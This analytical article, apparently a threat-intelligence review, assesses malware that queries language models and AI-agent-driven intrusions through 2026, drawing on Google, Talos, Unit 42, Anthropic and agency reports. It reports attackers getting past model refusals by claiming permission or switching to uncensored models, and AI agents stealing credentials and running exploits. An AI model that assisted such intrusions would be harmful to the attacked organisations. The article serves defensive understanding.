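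The detection figures support the sceptics less than they seem to. O'Flaherty quotes Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4, who said that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PromptLock and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. (He may have meant PROMPTFLUX rather than PromptLock, since the description he attributes to Google is Google's description of PROMPTFLUX.) But if only a little over a third of scanners flag a program, most miss it. These scans don't test behavioural detection, though, so actual protection could be considerably higher.

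David Sancho of Trend Micro, another security company, told O'Flaherty that malware which depends on someone else's service has more ways to fail, and that Google had already disabled the keys, making new infections ineffective. He spoke as if all the samples called Gemini, but only PROMPTFLUX does in Google's list. Disabling Gemini keys would not affect LameHug, and QUIETVAULT doesn't need a key from the attacker.

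Google had already conceded part of the sceptics' case in its report, where it called the technique "nascent" and labelled two of the five families experimental. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of it was experimental but was "a step forward from hypothetical". Some of the criticism also didn't address Google's main claim, which was about programs that query a model while they run. Goodin presented the samples as malware built with generative AI and compared them with the work of professional developers, which is a reasonable way to judge AI-written malware. But poor code in the first few examples doesn't tell us much about whether malware that queries a model as it runs could work.

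The sceptics were still right about the harm. Neither Google nor anyone replying to them pointed to a victim who lost more because the malware used a model. Goodin's point about defences also stands, though "no operational effect" would be too strong if it meant that nothing was stolen, since attackers did use LameHug and QUIETVAULT.

### Families reported in 2026

Google was more restrained three months later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that experimental AI malware had not produced any "revolutionary paradigm shifts". Its main new example was HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025. HONESTCUE prompts Gemini to write a short program that downloads and runs more malware, then compiles this code in memory so that it is never saved to disk.

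HONESTCUE's request is harmless by itself, because plenty of legitimate software downloads a file and opens it. Gemini is therefore unlikely to refuse it. The request also specifies the program in such detail that the model contributes very little, and the attacker still supplies the malware that finally runs. A single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples, which led Google to suspect that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

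CLOSEDQUORUM, the program that consults four models, is the design that gives models the most control. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found it and announced it on 22 September 2026. The program asks each model in turn what to do next, counts the answers as votes, and carries out the most popular action (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). It is built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Once running, it needs no orders from a person and no command server run by the attacker.

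It is not clear that anyone has ever used CLOSEDQUORUM. Talos had no confirmation of an attack, and the publicly distributed copy contained placeholders where the API keys should be. The researchers worked out the voting system by reading the code and never saw the whole process run. They did find development versions with a mechanism for inserting keys, and they linked the developer to 2025 posts on credit-card fraud forums. According to TechSpot, they could not identify the developer. The criminal connection makes CLOSEDQUORUM more worrying than a university prototype, but it is no better evidence of harm.

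Fetterman argues that CLOSEDQUORUM is important because of "effort displacement", meaning that it takes over a whole phase of an attack and continues while the attacker sleeps. This would matter a great deal for a break-in that requires judgement, such as moving through a company's network. It matters less for CLOSEDQUORUM's job, because ordinary password-stealing malware already collects credentials and wallets automatically. The models also choose from a limited set of actions, so they can change the order of the theft more easily than its methods.

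A month later Talos reported a program with better evidence of real use. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) describes a toolkit for controlling infected Windows computers that can record keystrokes, steal credentials and lock the screen for ransom. It also lets the attacker send any request to OpenAI's models from the victim's machine, for example to analyse stolen data. Talos found a live control server and concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 was more than a proof of concept. The server shows that someone was operating the toolkit, but Raghuprasad does not identify any victims.

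NIK C2 only partly fits the definition of LLM-powered malware. It queries a model while it runs, but it passes the answer to the attacker, who decides what to do with it. The attacker could get the same answer by copying the stolen data into a chatbot. Sending the request through the victim's computer saves that step, and OpenAI sees the victim's IP address. Raghuprasad does not say whether this was the purpose.

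Even with these additions, the list is short. Fetterman told reporters that when LameHug appeared, he had expected a "big boom of AI-enabled malware". TechSpot reports that about a year later he could find roughly nine named families, some of them research prototypes. He then found about 20 more samples while developing CAIRN, the search tool used to find CLOSEDQUORUM. Some of those 20 may never query a model, because Fetterman (2026), in *Introducing CAIRN*, defines AI-integrated malware to include programs that only attack AI systems or steal access to them.

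## How common it is and how else attackers use AI

A few malware families could still cause many infections, since one program can reach thousands of computers. The best available attempt at a count is McBroom's August 2026 study for Unit 42, which began with 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way. McBroom searched for the samples in records from computers that Palo Alto Networks protects and found 12 of them, or about 3%. The company's software raised alerts on all 12 and, according to McBroom, blocked every one.

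### Twelve samples out of 405

The collection deliberately included LLM-powered malware, AI-written malware, and programs that only used an AI brand name, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in their filenames. Most of the samples that never reached a customer were demonstrations, fake AI products, or copies of well-known AI malware that companies had submitted to test their own defences.

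McBroom appears to have found no LLM-powered malware on customers' computers. The 12 samples belong to five families, and McBroom does not describe any of them as querying a model while it runs. Eight are versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think a language model partly wrote. (McBroom's text counts seven, but the file list has eight, which brings the total to 12.) The most widespread sample was a fake recipe app, which appeared at more than 50 organisations. McBroom included another sample only because it arrived alongside lures that used AI brands.

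That zero is much less informative because the records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025. They end before CERT-UA reported LameHug and before the NYU team started on PromptLock. McBroom's collection includes LLM-powered ransomware that sounds like PromptLock, and PromptLock could not have appeared in those records. McBroom does not report how many of the 405 samples are too recent to appear in them, so the 3% may be too low even for the collection.

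The search also looked for exact copies of known files, so it would miss a version an attacker had changed slightly. It covered only one company's customers, who have at least one good security product, and couldn't count attacks that used malware nobody had collected. Palo Alto Networks' commercial interest could bias the count either way, since a frighteningly high number could also help it sell security products.

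Even samples that query a model may gain nothing from it. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an earlier Unit 42 study of two such programs. One stole data and was supposed to use GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its connection to the model did not work, and the researchers called it "AI theater". The other asked a model whether the computer looked safe to attack before installing its payload.

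### Hutchins's argument

Marcus Hutchins, the critic of PROMPTFLUX, made a more general argument about AI in an April 2026 interview with Expel, the security company where he works. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, summarises it for Expel as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that AI lets more people carry out attacks, and more cheaply, but has not made the best attacks any better.

Hutchins tried writing malware with AI, both as an expert and while posing as a beginner. As a beginner, he tended to get malware that did not work. An attacker with moderate skill would get working code, but models tend to use the most common methods, which are also the ones security products detect best. As an expert, Hutchins worked a little faster with AI but found no technique he could not have found without it.

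He also argued that volume was never the bottleneck for malware, since attackers had infected millions of machines before AI. This is convincing for malware that spreads automatically, but less so for break-ins where someone has to work through each victim's network, because skilled people have limited time.

Scholes does not name the models Hutchins tested or say how many attempts he made, so the experiment is hard to evaluate. The slogan also doesn't quite fit the experiment, because if beginners get malware that doesn't work, AI has lowered the floor mainly for people who already have some knowledge.

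### What AI companies see

AI companies have evidence that security companies lack because they can observe attackers who use their services. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal based in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built essential parts, including the encryption, without Claude. This was AI-written malware, so cutting off the seller's account would not disable copies already sold.

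The evidence that the seller depended on Claude is in the account's conversations, which outsiders can't read. Outsiders could examine the forum advertisements or a copy of the ransomware, but they couldn't tell from either what the seller could have done alone. The case also doesn't establish that buyers successfully extorted anyone.

OpenAI's threat reports describe similar help with coding. In June 2025 the company reported that a Russian-speaking developer had used ChatGPT to write Windows malware and hidden it in a fake gaming tool. Some samples reached VirusTotal, but OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution. In October 2025 it concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the company cannot observe attackers who switch to open-weight models.

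Anthropic said in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work and people making a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

Google has a wider view because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a 2026 Mandiant case. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot and written instructions to set up AI agents. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the credentials belonged to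 third parties, and the attacker reached a scale and speed usually associated with larger groups. The assumption in ITPro's headline is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how many attackers use AI.

### Logs from attackers' machines

Cisco Talos studied attackers' use of AI without relying on the AI companies, by reading the prompt records that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the computers that run them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers had exposed these files online by mistake. Talos' analysis, published in August 2026, includes extracts but not the total number of logs. Outsiders can therefore check its reasoning about individual cases, but they can't tell how typical those cases are. Careless attackers are also likely to be overrepresented, because the method only covers people who left their logs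 exposed.

Most of the cases involve AI-written tools, agent-driven intrusion or both. Talos does not describe any LLM-powered malware among them.

One French-speaking attacker used AI to turn published research on a web software flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. The target list contained 9,180 hosts, and the files Talos recovered included data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Such a low rate matters less when the attack is automated. Talos rated the attacker as a novice-to-intermediate developer who was better at carrying out intrusions than at programming. In this case, it recovered the tools, their output and instructions to the AI, but no conversations.

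Other attackers achieved less for their effort. A Portuguese-speaking operator had an AI run more than 500 commands across 64 sessions, including a password-guessing attempt that tried about 1.9 million candidates without a successful login. Some of this operator's work looked like legitimate security testing, so it may not all have been criminal. Another person, who understood little about programming, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model's replies contained no objections until after it had supplied the basic tool.

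One of the more successful operations Talos describes mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers and had up to 582 machines connected at once. The break-ins relied on weak or unchanged default passwords. The attacker used AI extensively to manage servers, but the AI logs found on the same server do not directly connect AI with the mining tools, so they are not enough to show that the attack was AI-powered.

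The models' safety training gave victims little protection. Attackers often got help by claiming to have permission, and one attacker switched to an uncensored model after the original refused. But Talos saw some models keep refusing, particularly when the users were inexperienced.

VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a second set of logs of agent-driven intrusion, which the research company OpenAnalysis recovered from a compromised computer. The attackers had installed Claude and Codex on that computer, so investigators could read the agents' prompts, actions and output files.

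### An attack with nobody at the keyboard

In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an exposed server running several AI agents, connected to both commercial and locally run models. When a security update for popular web software came out, the agents compared the old and new code, worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that this data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, and that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code.

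Otto describes an attack with no human at any stage, but the sentence quoted from Google says, more narrowly, that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". The server held scripts for later stages, such as guessing passwords and keeping access, but Otto does not say that the agents chose when to run them. A person also had to build the system and supply its API keys. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that a comment in one file described the system as a pilot.

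It may not have been the first automated intrusion either. In August, Cisco Talos had described Hephaestus, a set of agents that could go from researching a victim to establishing lasting access without human action. Its operators had broken into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Hephaestus relied heavily on leaked data and internet scanning services, so Google's narrower claim about finding and exploiting flaws could still be right. Outsiders can't fully check either claim without the contents of the attackers' servers.

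These systems are relevant to judging LLM-powered malware because they put the model where it is more convenient for the attacker. On the attacker's own server, the model can be as large as the hardware allows, and its prompts and keys stay there instead of being sent to every victim as LameHug's were. The attacker can also use ordinary malware on the victim's machine. A model on the victim's side makes more sense when the malware has to work without contacting its operator, as CLOSEDQUORUM is meant to do.

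Aaron Walton, an Expel analyst, told Scholes about intruders who install OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, on a victim's computer and have Claude operate it. This is close to LLM-powered malware, but the attackers don't have to write any malware themselves.

### Forecasts and warnings

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published forecasts about AI in January 2024 and May 2025. Terms of probability have fixed meanings in British intelligence assessments: "almost certain" is at least 95%, "likely" is roughly 55 to 75%, "a realistic possibility" is 40 to 50%, and "unlikely" is 25 to 35%.

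| Forecast | NCSC's probability | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Right direction, but the clearest rise came late |
| 2024: by helping novices gain access, AI will add to the ransomware threat over two years | Likely | Some supporting cases, but no measurement |
| 2025: AI will further shorten the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain | Google's November case supports it |
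| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear before 2027 | Unlikely | Depends on "advanced" |

The NCSC wrote in 2024 that AI could produce malware that evades security filters, but only if it learned from good data on past attacks. It saw a realistic possibility that some states had enough of this data. McBroom's study doesn't test this, because a state with such malware would have strong reason to keep it out of public collections.

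CyberScoop reported that in November 2026 the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, which fits its 2024 forecast that the threat would come from improvements to existing methods. But that forecast covered only the two years to January 2026, which ended several months before the rise began.

The forecast about full automation is harder to judge. Google's system attacked flaws that already had fixes, which the NCSC might not call advanced. Even if Google's case counts, the forecast would not have been unreasonable, because events with a 25 to 35% chance happen fairly often. Hutchins's position has held up less well. In April he said that language models were too limited for end-to-end attacks unless someone built a system around them. Someone has since built one, and at least part of the attack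 no longer needed the human direction that Scholes's article said was still necessary.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". It says that campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. "Super Intelligence" here means AI, a term required by an executive order, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The warning concerns intrusions driven by AI agents, particularly with ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing a network's defences.

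The FBI gave no probabilities in its warning and did not say how many attacks there had been. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarising The Hacker News, reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them were first seen after the tool disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. Some belong to legitimate testers, so the figure does not measure attacks. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

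### Familiar methods, different attackers

Google, the NCSC and Hutchins agree that AI-assisted attackers mostly use familiar methods. Markovic quotes Google as writing that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with attackers still relying on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Google also found that the new agents sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects this to change.

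Researchers agree less about who benefits. Hutchins found that a beginner gets malware that doesn't work, while Talos saw beginners build working tools they could not improve. The ransomware seller Anthropic reported on had a product to advertise. These findings differ partly because they count different people as beginners. The French-speaking attacker knew how to run an intrusion and the ransomware seller knew where to find customers, whereas Hutchins was imagining someone with no relevant knowledge.

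Talos and Hutchins also disagree about skilled attackers. Hutchins found nothing revolutionary, but Talos reported that these attackers were building "astonishing capabilities", including systems for finding zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI. A large enough increase in the speed of finding zero-days would matter to defenders, who have to fix each flaw, even if, as Hutchins could reply, AI only speeds up what experts could already do. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. That count includes flaws that people found without AI.

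McBroom's tiny count is compatible with the agencies' warnings of a rise. McBroom counted malware files on computers up to June 2025, while the NCSC and FBI were describing intrusions in the autumn of 2026. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password and copies data with the system's own tools may leave no malware file to count.
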